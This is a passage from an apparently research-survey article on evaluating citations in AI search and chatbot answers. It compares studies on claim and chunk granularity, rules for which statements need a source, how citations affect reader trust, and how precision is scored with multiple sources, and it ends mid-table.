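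One question was about painting cast iron, and FActScore's prompt split the chatbot's reply into statements such as "The person is looking for information" and "This is a question". The coarser method produced four units, including "Prime the cast iron using an oil-based primer". GPT-4 then searched the web pages cited by AI search engines for sentences that supported the engines' replies. Its results were as follows.

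| Unit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Atomic fact | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Coarse unit | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.42 |

The atomic facts had the lowest recall, although one would expect more statements to retrieve more of the right evidence, perhaps along with irrelevant sentences. Ramu and colleagues think that splitting a sentence too finely dilutes its meaning. But coarse units were only slightly better than whole sentences here, partly because they skipped sentences that needed no evidence. On short answers about research papers, GPT-4 did better with atomic facts than with whole sentences, though coarse units were again the best. The right unit for finding evidence seems to depend on the answer, just as the choice of checker affects which unit works best for checking.

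### How much of the source to cite

In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked for one factual claim per statement and varied the size of the cited passage. They tested four open models, with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, on 585 questions about long documents. They divided each document into numbered chunks of k consecutive sentences, where k was 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. The model received the complete document every time and cited chunks by number as it wrote its answer.

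Larger chunks would have an unfair advantage if they let the model cite more text. Two chunks contain two sentences when k is 1, but 16 when k is 8. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated the citation volume of each statement, V = (number of cited chunks) × k, and compared chunk sizes only among statements with similar volumes. A statement that cites eight separate sentences is in the same group as one that cites a single chunk of eight.

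Another language model judged the citations. Precision was the share of cited chunks that contained relevant information, and recall measured whether the cited text as a whole supported the statement fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). The F1 score combines the two. The table shows how much the best chunk size improved F1 over the smallest size with enough data, with the best value of k in brackets.

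| Sentences cited | Smallest k | Llama 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Llama 70B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | 1 | 22% (4) | 29% (4) | 35% (4) | 48% (4) |
| 8–15 | 1 | 67% (4) | 52% (8) | 80% (8) | 52% (8) |
| 16–31 | 2 | 2% (8) | 34% (16) | 70% (4) | 97% (8) |
| 32–63 | 4 | 42% (16) | 39% (8) | 39% (32) | 5% (16) |

The smallest chunk was never the best. Chunks of four or eight sentences were best in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and the median gain was 40%. Only the top two rows compare larger chunks with single sentences, because the models seldom cited 16 or more sentences one by one. Answer accuracy hardly depended on chunk size.

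Wang and colleagues think that splitting a document into single sentences breaks connections that a citation needs. In their example, the document names a man called Alberic III in one sentence and explains a family relationship in the sentences after it. A model that could cite single sentences cited the one with his name, which did not support its claim about the relationship. A larger chunk contained both his name and the explanation of the relationship.

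Part of the gain may come from how precision counts chunks. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences, only two of which are relevant, but those two fully support the statement. If it cites each sentence separately, precision is 2/8, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.4. If it cites all eight as one chunk, all three scores are 1, even though the reader gets the same text.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this leniency but answer that recall, which it doesn't affect, usually falls when chunks become very large. That is good evidence against very large chunks, but it doesn't show that medium chunks are better than small ones. Recall was highest at the smallest size in seven of the 16 comparisons. For statements that cited four to seven sentences, the smallest size had the highest recall in three of the four models.

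The main comparison also leaves out statements that cited only one sentence, since no larger chunk could be that short. Yet supporters of fine citation have a single well-chosen sentence in mind. The study shows that models do badly when they assemble evidence from many separate sentences, a narrower result than the study's title suggests.

Choosing the best of several sizes after seeing the scores would also exaggerate the gain. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues used half of the questions to choose one size for each of four types of task, then tested those sizes on the other half. The F1 score was on average 23% higher than with single sentences. The judge may have made mistakes, but its F1 ratings exactly matched the researchers' own for 81% of 200 statements. The experiment also supplied the right document, which a real search engine might fail to retrieve.

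The best chunk size, k, varied with the task. Among statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, all four models did best with k = 4 on questions that combine facts from separate passages, while three of them did best with k = 16 on summaries of government reports. In the same group of statements, the largest model ranked last at k = 2 and first at k = 16, so a benchmark that allows only one citation size may rank models partly by how well that size suits them.

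### What the reader has to read

Short passages are meant to save the reader time, but they may save very little when there are many of them. When the models in this experiment cited 8 to 15 single sentences, they cited about nine per statement, and the judge found only 30% to 39% of them relevant. While rating citations by hand, Wang and colleagues often had to read beyond chunks of one or two sentences to judge a claim. With chunks of 16 or more sentences, they spent most of their effort finding the relevant part. They present this as an impression, since they did not time anyone.

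*LAQuer* (Localized Attribution Queries; Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) lets the reader decide what needs evidence. In the paper's example, a chatbot says that consumers deserve to know what they are eating and that labels on genetically modified food could reduce confusion and distrust. A citation for the whole sentence sends the reader to two articles. With LAQuer, the reader highlights "They deserve to know what they are eating", the system replaces "They" with "Consumers", and a language model picks out the words in the sources that support that claim.

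The method greatly shortens the evidence. For answers to questions, the source documents averaged 4,637 words, not counting very common words such as "the", and the selected passages averaged 38. For summaries of several articles, the length fell from 1,682 words to 32. But the short passages often failed to support the claim. In a small manual check, the full documents supported 91% of the selected claims in answers, while the short passages supported 60%. For summaries, support fell from 92% to 39%. The selected words often left out the broader subject of the document. For example, one passage covered the issues in a claim but not its reference to the Supreme Court.

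No readers took part in these tests. GPT-4o split the answers and summaries into facts, and a program matched each fact to words a reader might have highlighted. Hirsch and colleagues also estimated how much less a reader would have to read if a system could find exactly the right source words, using a collection in which people had marked the evidence for summaries. The words behind one fact averaged 128 characters, compared with 231 for those behind a whole summary sentence, a reduction of about 45%.

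LAQuer shows that a system doesn't have to fix the size of a statement before anyone reads it, but it still has to decide how much of the source to show. It could cite a whole paragraph and highlight the few words that matter most, so that readers know where to start and can still see the context. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Hirsch and colleagues measured how long people take to check a citation, so their results don't show how long that paragraph should be.

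## Which statements need a citation?

One of the three complications that Bohnet and colleagues named was deciding which statements in a long reply need attribution. The decision affects a reply's score, because citation recall counts only the statements that need support. Two evaluators who agree about every citation in a reply can still report different recall if they disagree about which statements to count.

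Commercial systems differ in how much they cite. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) examined 1,517 references from nine chatbots and found notable differences in how many each gave. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports averages of one to eight citations per response, depending on the platform and the setting. A reply with twenty sentences and eight citations leaves at least twelve sentences without cited evidence, unless some citations cover several sentences.

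### Every statement about the world

Liu and colleagues' 2023 study of AI search engines has the strictest rule, which is that every statement about the external world needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic". A system can be wrong about anything, and what seems obvious to one reader may be new to another. The main exceptions are statements about the system itself, such as a chatbot saying it cannot ban books, and questions to the user, such as "Would you like to learn more?" The study's annotators removed these sentences before judging the rest.

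Under this rule, nobody has to guess what the reader knows, and a system can't raise its score by passing off a doubtful claim as common knowledge. But citing everything has drawbacks. In the opinion piece *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023) warn that text with citations after every statement is harder to read, that people tend to trust a statement more because it has a citation, and that many will never open the source. A truism can also be hard to support. Few web pages state that bicycles don't use petrol, so a system that has to cite something may attach a page that only mentions bicycles.

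Shaier and colleagues suggest asking instead whether the source of the text is obvious and whether the text states an objective truth. A translation needs no citation because its source is the text that the user supplied. A simplified version of an article mostly needs none either, but any explanation that the program adds needs one. They designed the test for kinds of task, and it is less reliable for single statements. In one of their examples, a chatbot says that penguins can jump six feet out of the water, which they say needs a citation, and then "I think elephants can do the same", which they say doesn't. But the second sentence is still a factual claim about what elephants can do, even with the words "I think".

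### What someone might challenge

Wikipedia asks for sources for claims that are "challenged or likely to be challenged". To work out what this means in practice, Redi, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Citation Needed*, condensed the guidance for editors of the English, French and Italian editions into 28 rules and asked 36 editors which sentences needed a citation and why. They arrived at eight reasons to cite and five reasons not to. The table leaves out the "other" category on each side.

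| Reasons to cite | Reasons not to cite |
|---|---|
| Direct quotation or close paraphrase | Common knowledge |
| Statistics or data | Opening section of an article that gives the source later |
| Surprising or controversial claim | Plot or characters of the book or film that the article is about |
| Someone's opinion | Source already given elsewhere in the paragraph or article |
| Someone's private life | |
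| Technical or scientific claim | |
| Historical fact that is not common knowledge | |

Only the exemption for common knowledge leaves the reader without a source. In the other three cases, the reader can find one elsewhere in the article or in the work the article describes. *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. A sentence that puts London's regional product in 2019 at £503 billion needs a citation, but one that explains how the scientists in *Avatar* explore Pandora does not, because the film is the source.

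Editors apply these rules unevenly. Redi and colleagues removed the citations from some of Wikipedia's best articles and asked individual editors which sentences needed one. The editors identified nearly all the sentences that originally had a citation, but also requested citations for many that did not. Their average F1 score was 0.766, compared with 0.904 for a small neural network trained on articles of the same quality. The comparison favours the network because the original citations were treated as the correct answers, so an editor's request for an extra source counted as an error.

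The network could also use a clue that has little to do with what a sentence claims. In these articles, being in the opening section was the feature most strongly correlated with having a citation, at −0.62. The most strongly correlated single word, "say", reached only 0.11. Much of what the network learned would be useless for a chatbot's reply, because the reply has no opening section that summarizes a longer article with sources.

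Quaremba and colleagues extended this work to 18 languages, again using the best articles. They counted a sentence as needing a citation if it had one or if its paragraph ended with one. By this measure, 98% of the English sentences they collected needed a citation, but only 69% of the German ones. English editors come close to the strict rule of Liu and colleagues, at least in their best articles, despite the exemption for common knowledge. The gap probably reflects editors' habits more than differences in what the sentences claim.

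Small language models can learn these habits. After training on 5,000 English sentences, three models with 8 billion parameters predicted the labels with about 90% accuracy on a test where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.2 reached at most 82% with instructions and examples but no training on the task. In the five languages with the fewest training resources, the small models averaged 66% to 67%.

The labels are less reliable outside the best articles. On about 100 sentences from random English articles, one of the trained models' predictions matched the existing citations 63% of the time. After the researchers corrected the labels by hand, mostly for sentences that needed a source but had none, the match rose to 87%. A missing citation in an ordinary article is therefore weak evidence that the sentence doesn't need one.

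Wikipedia's rule also depends on having many readers. Any of them can challenge a sentence by tagging it "citation needed", and another editor can then add a source for everyone. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, and the system has to predict what that person will doubt. The reader can ask for a source afterwards, but only if they think to question the claim.

### What can be checked, and what is worth checking

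Programs that split text into claims, such as VeriScore and Claimify, often instead keep anything that someone could verify. This rule excludes opinions and offers of help, which no source could verify, but keeps truisms. It also relies on a program to recognize verifiable claims, and any claim the program misses is left out of the score. VeriScore had low coverage, so it could miss claims often.

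Fact-checkers can't check every verifiable claim, so they select by public importance. *MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 123,722 texts in 16 languages for training programs to make this selection. Under its criteria, a claim is worth checking if it matters for public policy, health or safety, if people dispute it, if it could change opinions or behaviour, or if it comes from an influential person or institution. Matters of taste, trivia and common knowledge don't qualify, and neither do claims that would do little harm if false, such as the paper's example "The shop on 5th Street closes at 9 PM".

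This makes sense for a journalist who has to choose among thousands of posts. It suits a chatbot much less well, because the user may have asked when a shop closes. The closing time is then the statement in the reply that most needs a source, even though it matters little to the public.

The fact-checkers' rule and Wikipedia's rule can also give opposite results for the same sentence. Hyben and colleagues took their formally written examples of sentences not worth checking from Wikipedia, and gave every sentence they took that label because they considered Wikipedia common knowledge. The sentence about London's regional product would have received the same label. Their formal examples of claims worth checking came from fact-checking articles, so a program might do well on the formal half of the collection just by recognizing an encyclopedia's style.

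When Redi and colleagues applied their Wikipedia-trained network to sentences from political debates on British and American television, it classified most of them as needing no citation. A program trained on one community's idea of what needs a source can't be assumed to work for another.

### Where the statement came from

None of these rules considers what the system had read when it wrote the reply, which is the starting point of *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025). Evaluations based on AIS usually compare a statement only with the passages it cites, and a statement without citations scores zero. Xu and colleagues object that some statements come from outside the retrieved passages, and that none of those passages could support them.

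Their annotators read the user's question, up to ten retrieved passages and the whole response, then assign each sentence to one of four origins. The shares below come from four language models' 1,200 responses to 300 questions.

| Origin of the sentence | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | 87.0% | Newton's first law establishes the concept of inertia |
| The user's question | 0.6% | "You're asking about the significance of Newton's First Law of Motion" |
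| Earlier parts of the response | 9.3% | An Oreo without its filling therefore has 21.6 calories |
| The model's own knowledge | 3.1% | The formula of phenol, when the passages give only its molar mass |

Only sentences in the top row can cite the retrieved passages, so the annotators rate citations only for those sentences. They first edit the citations, deleting any misleading or redundant ones and any weaker than an available alternative, and adding any missing ones. They then rate the original citations from 1 to 5. They can also see the passages the system retrieved but didn't cite, so they can mark down a citation to a science-fiction script when a physics book was available. Three people labelled each response, and they agreed almost perfectly about the sentences' origins, with a score of 0.980 out of 1.

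There are good reasons to exempt the other sentences. A reader who has seen the calories in a whole Oreo and in its filling can check the subtraction without a source. If an evaluator penalized every sentence without a citation, a system could raise its score by citing an irrelevant passage for a sentence like the one about phenol.

But sentences from the model's own knowledge are also the hardest for a reader to check, because they have no source and the reader can't derive them from the question or the rest of the response. If the formula for phenol were wrong, the reader couldn't tell from the page.

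The exemption covers only 3.1% of sentences, some of which are just transitions, but the share would probably be higher in ordinary use. Xu and colleagues told the models to answer using only the passages, an instruction that chatbots don't always have. The annotators also assigned a sentence to the passages if it mixed information from a passage with the model's own knowledge, so the top row includes some claims that no passage supports.

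One such sentence states that a network hub repeats everything it receives, whereas a switch can identify and direct traffic. The cited passage supports only the part about the hub. Xu and colleagues argue that even the best available citation can't earn the highest rating here, because the reader can't verify the whole sentence with it. Yet if the model had put the claim about the switch in its own sentence, the annotators would have exempted it from needing a citation, and it would not have lowered the score.

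In an extreme case, a reply might contain ten sentences, one with a good citation and nine that the model wrote from its own knowledge. The exemption excludes those nine, so the reply gets a perfect rating, although its recall under the rule of Liu and colleagues is 10%. The objection therefore succeeds if someone uses the rating to measure how much of a reply a reader can check, but it is weaker if they use it to measure how well a system used the passages it had. A statement can still need a source when those passages don't support it. For example, a phenol formula that is missing from ten passages is easy to find with another search.

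Xu and colleagues suggest that a system could mark statements from its own knowledge with a symbol such as [P], so that the reader would know which statements to look up. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the model to cite what it got from a document and to answer from its own knowledge, without a citation, if the document is irrelevant. Without a mark like [P], a reader can't tell whether an uncited sentence is common knowledge, an inference or an unsupported claim. This instruction also works only if the model can tell where its information came from. It may not be able to, since Wallat and colleagues describe post-rationalization, in which a model answers from its training and then attaches a matching document.

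The exemption for the user's question also has a gap, although it covers few sentences. If someone asks when a linguist invented the lightbulb, and the reply begins by repeating that a linguist invented it, that sentence needs no citation because it adds nothing to the question. The false presuppositions that Kim and colleagues studied could enter a reply this way.

Whether uncited sentences count can change which model scores best. Xu and colleagues scored responses in two ways, using an automatic version of their ratings. One score penalized sentences that lacked a needed citation, and the other ignored every uncited sentence, since a user may pay attention only to the cited ones. GPT-4o beat Llama-3-70b 0.949 to 0.926 when uncited sentences were ignored, but lost 0.898 to 0.909 when missing citations were penalized. With the same change, LongCite-9B, a model trained to write answers with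 citations, fell from 0.843 to 0.564.

### One answer under six rules

An invented example shows how far the rules differ. A user asks why so many people in the town of Aldmere cycle to work, and a chatbot replies with six sentences:

1. Many people in Aldmere cycle to work.
2. In 2025, 40% of the town's workers travelled by bicycle. [1]
3. Bicycles do not use petrol.
4. The other 60% of workers travelled some other way.
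5. Cycling is the most enjoyable way to travel.
6. Would you like a map of the cycle routes?

The reply restates the question, then gives a statistic, a truism, an inference, an opinion and an offer of help. Only the statistic has a citation, and the cited page fully supports it. Suppose none of the retrieved passages mentions petrol.

| Which statements need a citation | Sentences | Citation recall |
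|---|---|---|
| Every statement about the world (Liu and colleagues) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1/5 = 20% |
| Anything verifiable (VeriScore) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/4 = 25% |
| Wikipedia's reasons (Redi and colleagues) | 2, 5 | 1/2 = 50% |
| Objective claims without an obvious source (Shaier and colleagues) | 2, 3 | 1/2 = 50% |
| Claims of public importance (Hyben and colleagues) | 2 | 1/1 = 100% |
| Statements from the retrieved passages (Xu and colleagues) | 2 | 1/1 = 100% |

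Several entries are debatable. An annotator might decide that the opinion is not about the external world, which would raise the recall in the top row to 25%. Under Wikipedia's rule, the citation for the statistic also covers the first and fourth sentences, but the opinion needs a source because it isn't clear whose opinion it is. The statistic has public importance only if it matters to something like transport policy; otherwise, no sentence needs a citation and recall is undefined.

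Recall ranges from 20% to 100% for the same text and single citation, depending on the rule for which statements need a citation. A recall figure therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the rule. Two rules can also give the same recall but disagree about which sentences need a citation. Under both rules that give 50%, one sentence lacks a required citation, but it is the opinion under Wikipedia's rule and the truism under Shaier and colleagues' rule.

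The evaluator must also decide how to score exempt sentences. The table leaves them out. According to Xu and colleagues, the measure released with LongCite instead gives full marks to statements that need no citation, which inflates the scores of long responses with many such statements. For the Aldmere reply, this would raise recall under Wikipedia's rule from 1/2 to 5/6. If the chatbot removed its only citation, the reply would still score 4/6, or 67%.

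### Do models share people's preferences?

The rules above come from researchers, editors and fact-checkers. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) instead showed 402 ordinary people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which sentence in each pair should have a citation. They kept 2,596 pairs after removing those with broken text, then gave the same choices to 11 language models.

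Wikipedia editors had already tagged each sentence with a problem, such as vague wording, jargon or doubtful accuracy, and Ando and Harada grouped these tags into eight categories. People preferred to see citations on medical statements, choosing a medical sentence over a vague one 75.9% of the time and over a sentence from any other category at least 57% of the time. But the medical category contained only claims that an editor had tagged as needing a source, so the preference may be due as much to which claims editors pick out as to medicine in general.

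No model matched people's choices very often. DeepSeek matched them on 62.7% of the pairs, followed by Qwen Max with 62.4%, Llama 70B with 61.6%, Claude Sonnet 4 with 61.5% and GPT-5 with 61.2%. The smallest Llama model scored 50%, the same as guessing would. With about 2,600 pairs, the differences among the top five are small enough to be due to chance.

It is hard to say whether 62.7% is poor, because only one person judged each pair. Suppose that in every pair, 63% of people would choose one sentence and 37% the other. A model that always made the more popular choice would match a single annotator 63% of the time, so DeepSeek's score would be almost the highest possible. If nearly everyone agreed about each pair, the same score would be poor. Ando and Harada repeated some pairs to check that each participant answered consistently, but that doesn't measure how often different people agree.

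The models differed most clearly from people in how often they chose sentences that editors had tagged "citation needed". Ando and Harada write that models are as much as 27% more likely than people to choose them. That is a relative difference, since people chose such sentences 58.7% of the time and Llama 70B chose them 74.8% of the time, a gap of 16 percentage points. The models have probably seen many tagged sentences in their training data, and may have learned what editors object to.

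The models chose sentences with numbers less often than people did, though some were very close.

| Type of sentence | People | Model furthest below people | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a number | 61.9% | 48.0% (Mistral Small) | 61.6% | 61.0% |
| Contains a person's name | 51.7% | 41.3% (Llama 70B) | 48.5% | 51.2% |

Ando and Harada say that people typically demand citations for sentences with numbers and sentences with names. The figures support this for numbers, which Wikipedia's rule also singles out, but not for names. People chose sentences with names only 51.7% of the time.

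Training on the human choices had mixed results. Ando and Harada used Direct Preference Optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred option in each pair. They trained five models on about 1,200 pairs and tested them on 1,288 others. Agreement rose by 11.8% for the smallest Llama model, 9.7% for Mistral Large and 9.1% for Llama 3B, but fell by 0.2% for Mistral Small and 1.6% for Llama 70B. These changes are also relative, so the smallest Llama went from about 50% to about 56%, still below most of the untrained models. Mistral Large would rise from about 60% to 65% if it started at roughly the same level on the test pairs as on the full set.

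The experiment made participants choose between two sentences, so it can't show how many citations people want. A participant might have thought that both sentences needed a citation, or that neither did.

### How citations affect readers' trust

Citing more statements would do little harm if citations made readers check claims. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of citations on 303 people, who each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. Each group's answers came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the cited pages were ones a search engine had found for the answer. For others, they were chosen at random from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

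In an experiment, people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. The statistical test treated about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten, so the results are less certain than the reported significance suggests. The answers were at most three sentences long and their citations were grouped in a list, so the experiment compared how many citations each answer had rather than which statements were cited.

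Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10%. Even this count is generous, because Ding and colleagues counted a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation, which displayed the page's address but not its contents. Participants shown five citations were more likely to check than those shown one. People who checked reported less trust, either because they already had doubts or because of what they found. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer about as much as people who saw no citations, with averages of 7.55 and 7.73.

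A much larger study, *Search Arena* (2025), suggests that people do prefer answers with more citations when they can compare two. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected more than 12,000 votes from people who each asked a question and chose between the replies of two unnamed systems with web search. They then estimated how strongly various features of a reply were associated with winning. A positive coefficient means that replies with more of a feature tended to win. The coefficient was 0.209 for the number of citations and 0.334 for length.

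For about 800 conversations, a language model also judged whether each cited page supported the claim it was attached to. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so irrelevant citations were associated with almost as much benefit as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. A system that cites more pages may also write better replies, and people may vote for those replies for reasons unrelated to the citations.

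The two studies differ on whether extra citations help, perhaps because a person who rates one short answer has nothing to compare it with. Neither study suggests that readers will notice an irrelevant citation without checking it, which weakens the case for putting a citation after every statement. Liu and colleagues' rule is still useful for scoring, because it shows how much of a reply lacks evidence, and citation precision penalizes irrelevant pages. When applied to writing replies, however, the rule encourages a system to attach weak sources to obvious statements, and readers may give the system credit for those citations.

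A system can also have evidence ready for every statement but show it only when a reader asks, as in the system by Hirsch and colleagues that lets readers highlight a claim. But people may not use more detailed evidence. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that compares each claim in an answer about scientific papers with claims and evidence from the papers themselves. In a test with 26 researchers, the interface lowered their trust in the answers compared with ordinary citations, but they edited the text in much the same way. They valued the idea of checking each claim, but did little of it because they were short of time, the software was slow and the display was complicated.

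## How is a statement attributed to several sources at once?

The last complication Bohnet and colleagues named is that a complex statement may need several sources. The reasons for citing more than one source can be quite different, as the table illustrates with invented pages about George Harrison's album *Wonderwall Music*.

| How the pages relate | What they contain | Statement |
|---|---|---|
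| Each is enough | Both date the album to November 1968 | The album came out in November 1968 |
| Each covers a part | One gives Harrison's date of birth, the other the album's date | Harrison was born in February 1943, and the album came out in November 1968 |
| They are enough only in combination | The same two pages | Harrison was 25 when the album came out |
| They conflict | One dates the album to November 1968, the other to December | The album came out in November 1968 |

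The statement with both dates and the statement about Harrison's age depend on joint support, meaning that the two pages together support each statement but neither page does alone. A program can split the statement with both dates into two statements that are each supported by one page, but it can't split the statement about his age this way, so that statement always needs both pages.

Attributed QA returns exactly one passage, so it can't show that several passages jointly support a statement or that they conflict. AIS can handle joint support because Rashkin and colleagues let the hearer reason over a set of passages.

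### When any one source is enough

Having several possible sources for a statement is a problem for evaluators who compare a system's citations with a fixed list of correct ones. Bohnet and colleagues relied on human raters, who can accept any paragraph that supports the answer, partly because they expected many answers to have several supporting paragraphs. They describe an earlier project in which annotators looked for more Wikipedia paragraphs to support known answers and raised the average from 1 to 1.57 paragraphs per question and answer.

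*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines the problem in long documents that contain charts and tables as well as text. Let C be the set of items that a system cites and G the set in the answer key. The usual scores are

precision = |C ∩ G| / |C| and recall = |C ∩ G| / |G|.

If the key lists only a chart, and the system cites a sentence that restates the chart, both scores are 0. The paper's corrected scores accept any item that supports a fact, and count the chart as found if other cited items cover everything it supports. In this example, both scores become 1. If a fact depends on several items together, the system must cite every item in one of the combinations the annotators listed.

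The researchers found 71 items that fully supported a fact but were missing from the key. Of these, 45 were in a different form from the listed evidence, such as text that restated an image. Scoring against a fixed key can therefore penalize a system for citing text instead of images, even though its citations are sound.

### Counting the useful citations

Recall is easy to extend to several sources. An evaluator checks whether all the passages cited for a statement together fully support it. Precision is harder because the evaluator must judge each citation individually, and some citations are useful only in combination with others.

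Liu and colleagues asked people whether each citation gave full, partial or no support, and whether a statement's citations together supported it fully. Citation precision is

(T_fs + T_ps) / N,

where N is the number of citations in the response and T_fs is the number that fully support their statement. T_ps is the number that partly support their statement, but it includes a citation only if the statement's citations together give full support and none of them does so alone.

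In an example from Liu and colleagues, a system states that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol. It cites one page that mentions only the heart and another that mentions only cholesterol. Neither page fully supports the statement, but together they do, so T_fs is 0, T_ps is 2 and precision is 2/2. They see no reason to penalize a system for combining information from two pages.

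If the system then adds a third page that mentions both benefits, that page supports the whole statement. The other two no longer count towards T_ps, so precision falls to 1/3, even though the reader still has the original pages and now has a better source as well. The system could restore its perfect score by deleting the two original pages.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, took a different approach for their benchmark, ALCE. They used an NLI model instead of human judges, and tested what happens when a citation is removed. Let φ(p, s) be 1 if the model predicts that the text p entails the statement s, and 0 otherwise. If C is the set of passages cited for s, recall is 1 when φ(C, s) = 1, with all the passages joined into one text. A citation c is irrelevant if

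φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1.

A citation does not count as precise if its passage doesn't support the statement on its own and the other cited passages still support the statement without it. Every other citation counts as precise, provided that the statement's recall is 1.

For the cycling example, this rule gives the same results, 2/2 for the two original pages and 1/3 once the third is added. Gao and colleagues didn't intend to forbid redundancy. They point out that human writers often cite extra sources to be more credible, and that readers may welcome several sources for important matters such as medical advice. Their rule allows two pages that each support the whole statement. But a page that independently confirms half of a medical claim counts as irrelevant under the rule, though it could be just as welcome.

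The two rules give different precision scores when several pages support the same part of a statement. Suppose the system cites two pages about the heart and two about cholesterol. Under the rule of Liu and colleagues, all four count and precision is 4/4. Under ALCE's rule, all four are irrelevant because removing any one leaves another page that supports the same part, so precision is 0/4, although recall is 1. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks partial support. They allowed at most three citations per statement, so this case couldn't arise in their experiments, but one page about the heart and two about cholesterol would still have a precision of only 1/3.

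*MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark for answers that draw on images as well as text, scores each citation 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support or 0 for none. A sentence's precision is the average score of its citations, and an answer's precision is the average precision of its sentences.

| Pages cited for the cycling statement | Liu and colleagues | ALCE | MAVIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each benefit | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0.50 |
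| One for each benefit, and one with both | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Two that each mention both | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1.00 |
| Two for each benefit | 4/4 | 0/4 | 0.50 |

Under the MAVIS rule, adding the better source raises precision, as it should. However, a statement that rests entirely on partial sources cannot score above 0.5, even if it has exactly the sources it needs.

A more lenient removal test would avoid most of these oddities. It would count a citation if it belongs to at least one set of passages that supports the statement but would no longer do so if any member were removed. The two original cycling pages form one such set and the page with both benefits forms another, so all three would count. For a statement with three citations, this test would need no extra verdicts, because ALCE's rule can already require one for each of the seven possible combinations (all three passages together,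 each pair, and each passage alone). However, a system could add redundant sources without penalty, which would give the reader more to read.

### Three running times on three pages

In the cycling example, each page supports a recognizable part of the statement. Rashkin and colleagues' example about the *Lord of the Rings* films is different. Their passage gives the running times as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement is that the trilogy runs for 558 minutes. Suppose each time is on a separate page and a system cites all three.

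ALCE's removal test handles this well in principle. No page alone supports a total of 558 minutes, and removing the page for the first, second or third film leaves a total of 380, 379 or 357 minutes. None of the citations is irrelevant, so precision is 3/3. This assumes that the NLI model can add the running times and identify which films belong to the trilogy. If it can't, recall and precision are both 0.

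The result is less certain under the rule of Liu and colleagues, which defines partial support as support for some of the information in the statement. The statement contains only the total and nothing about the individual films, so a strict annotator could decide that none of the three pages supports any part of it. Precision would then be 0/3, even though the annotator agrees that the pages together fully support the statement. A more generous annotator would count each page as partial support, which makes precision 3/3. The definition works for a statement that lists facts, but not for one that is a conclusion drawn from them.

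### Who vouches for the conclusion?

"According to these three pages, the trilogy runs for 558 minutes" attributes to the pages a total that none of them contains. Rashkin and colleagues accept this kind of inference, and it would be pedantic to reject such a simple sum. But the inference is riskier here than in their example, where all three numbers come from a single passage. A writer who lists three running times together presumably means comparable versions of the films. With separate pages, nobody has checked that the versions match, and one page might give the time for an extended edition. The total would then mix two versions, even though each page was right about its own film.

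Even with the right versions, the total is less precise than it looks. If each page gives its time to the nearest minute, each time could be off by up to half a minute, so the true total could be anywhere from 556.5 to 559.5 minutes.

A mistake on any one page can also make the conclusion wrong. Suppose each page has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.95³, or about 86%. If the system had instead found three independent pages that each gave the total, the chance that all of them were wrong would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000. That calculation wouldn't apply to the pages about the imaginary town of Veramoor, which all copied a single guess, because if the guess was wrong, so was every page. A statement with three citations can thus be more or less reliable than a statement with one, and the reader sees the same three marks in either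 case.

Wikipedia's policy against original research is stricter than AIS. It forbids editors to combine sources to reach or imply a conclusion that none of the sources states. It makes an exception for routine calculations, such as adding numbers or working out someone's age, so it would probably allow both the running time and Harrison's age.

The policy and the "According to" test can give different results when a sentence suggests more than it states. For example, one page might report that a town opened cycle lanes in 2021, and another that fewer people died on the town's roads in 2022 than in 2020. A chatbot cites both pages and writes, "Road deaths were lower after the town opened its cycle lanes." The sentence could pass the test, because the dates and figures support everything it states, and an explicature leaves out whatever a speaker merely suggests. But many readers would conclude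 that the lanes saved lives, which neither source claims, so a Wikipedia editor could object to the sentence.

Background knowledge can also reverse a rater's verdict on whether a source supports an answer. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, consider an answer stating that England last reached the quarter-finals of the football World Cup in 1990. The cited text reports that the team reached the semi-finals in 1990 and finished fourth in 2018. A rater who applies background knowledge only to the 1990 result may reason that semi-finalists must have played a quarter-final, and wrongly accept the answer. But a team that finishes fourth must have played one too, so the source contradicts the answer. A rater who assumed nothing about how the tournament works would also reject the answer, because the text doesn't mention quarter-finals.

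### Unions, intersections and chains

The same researchers built a benchmark, CAQA, to test how well models judge combined evidence. It sorts evidence into four types, which could apply to Harrison as follows.

| Type | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
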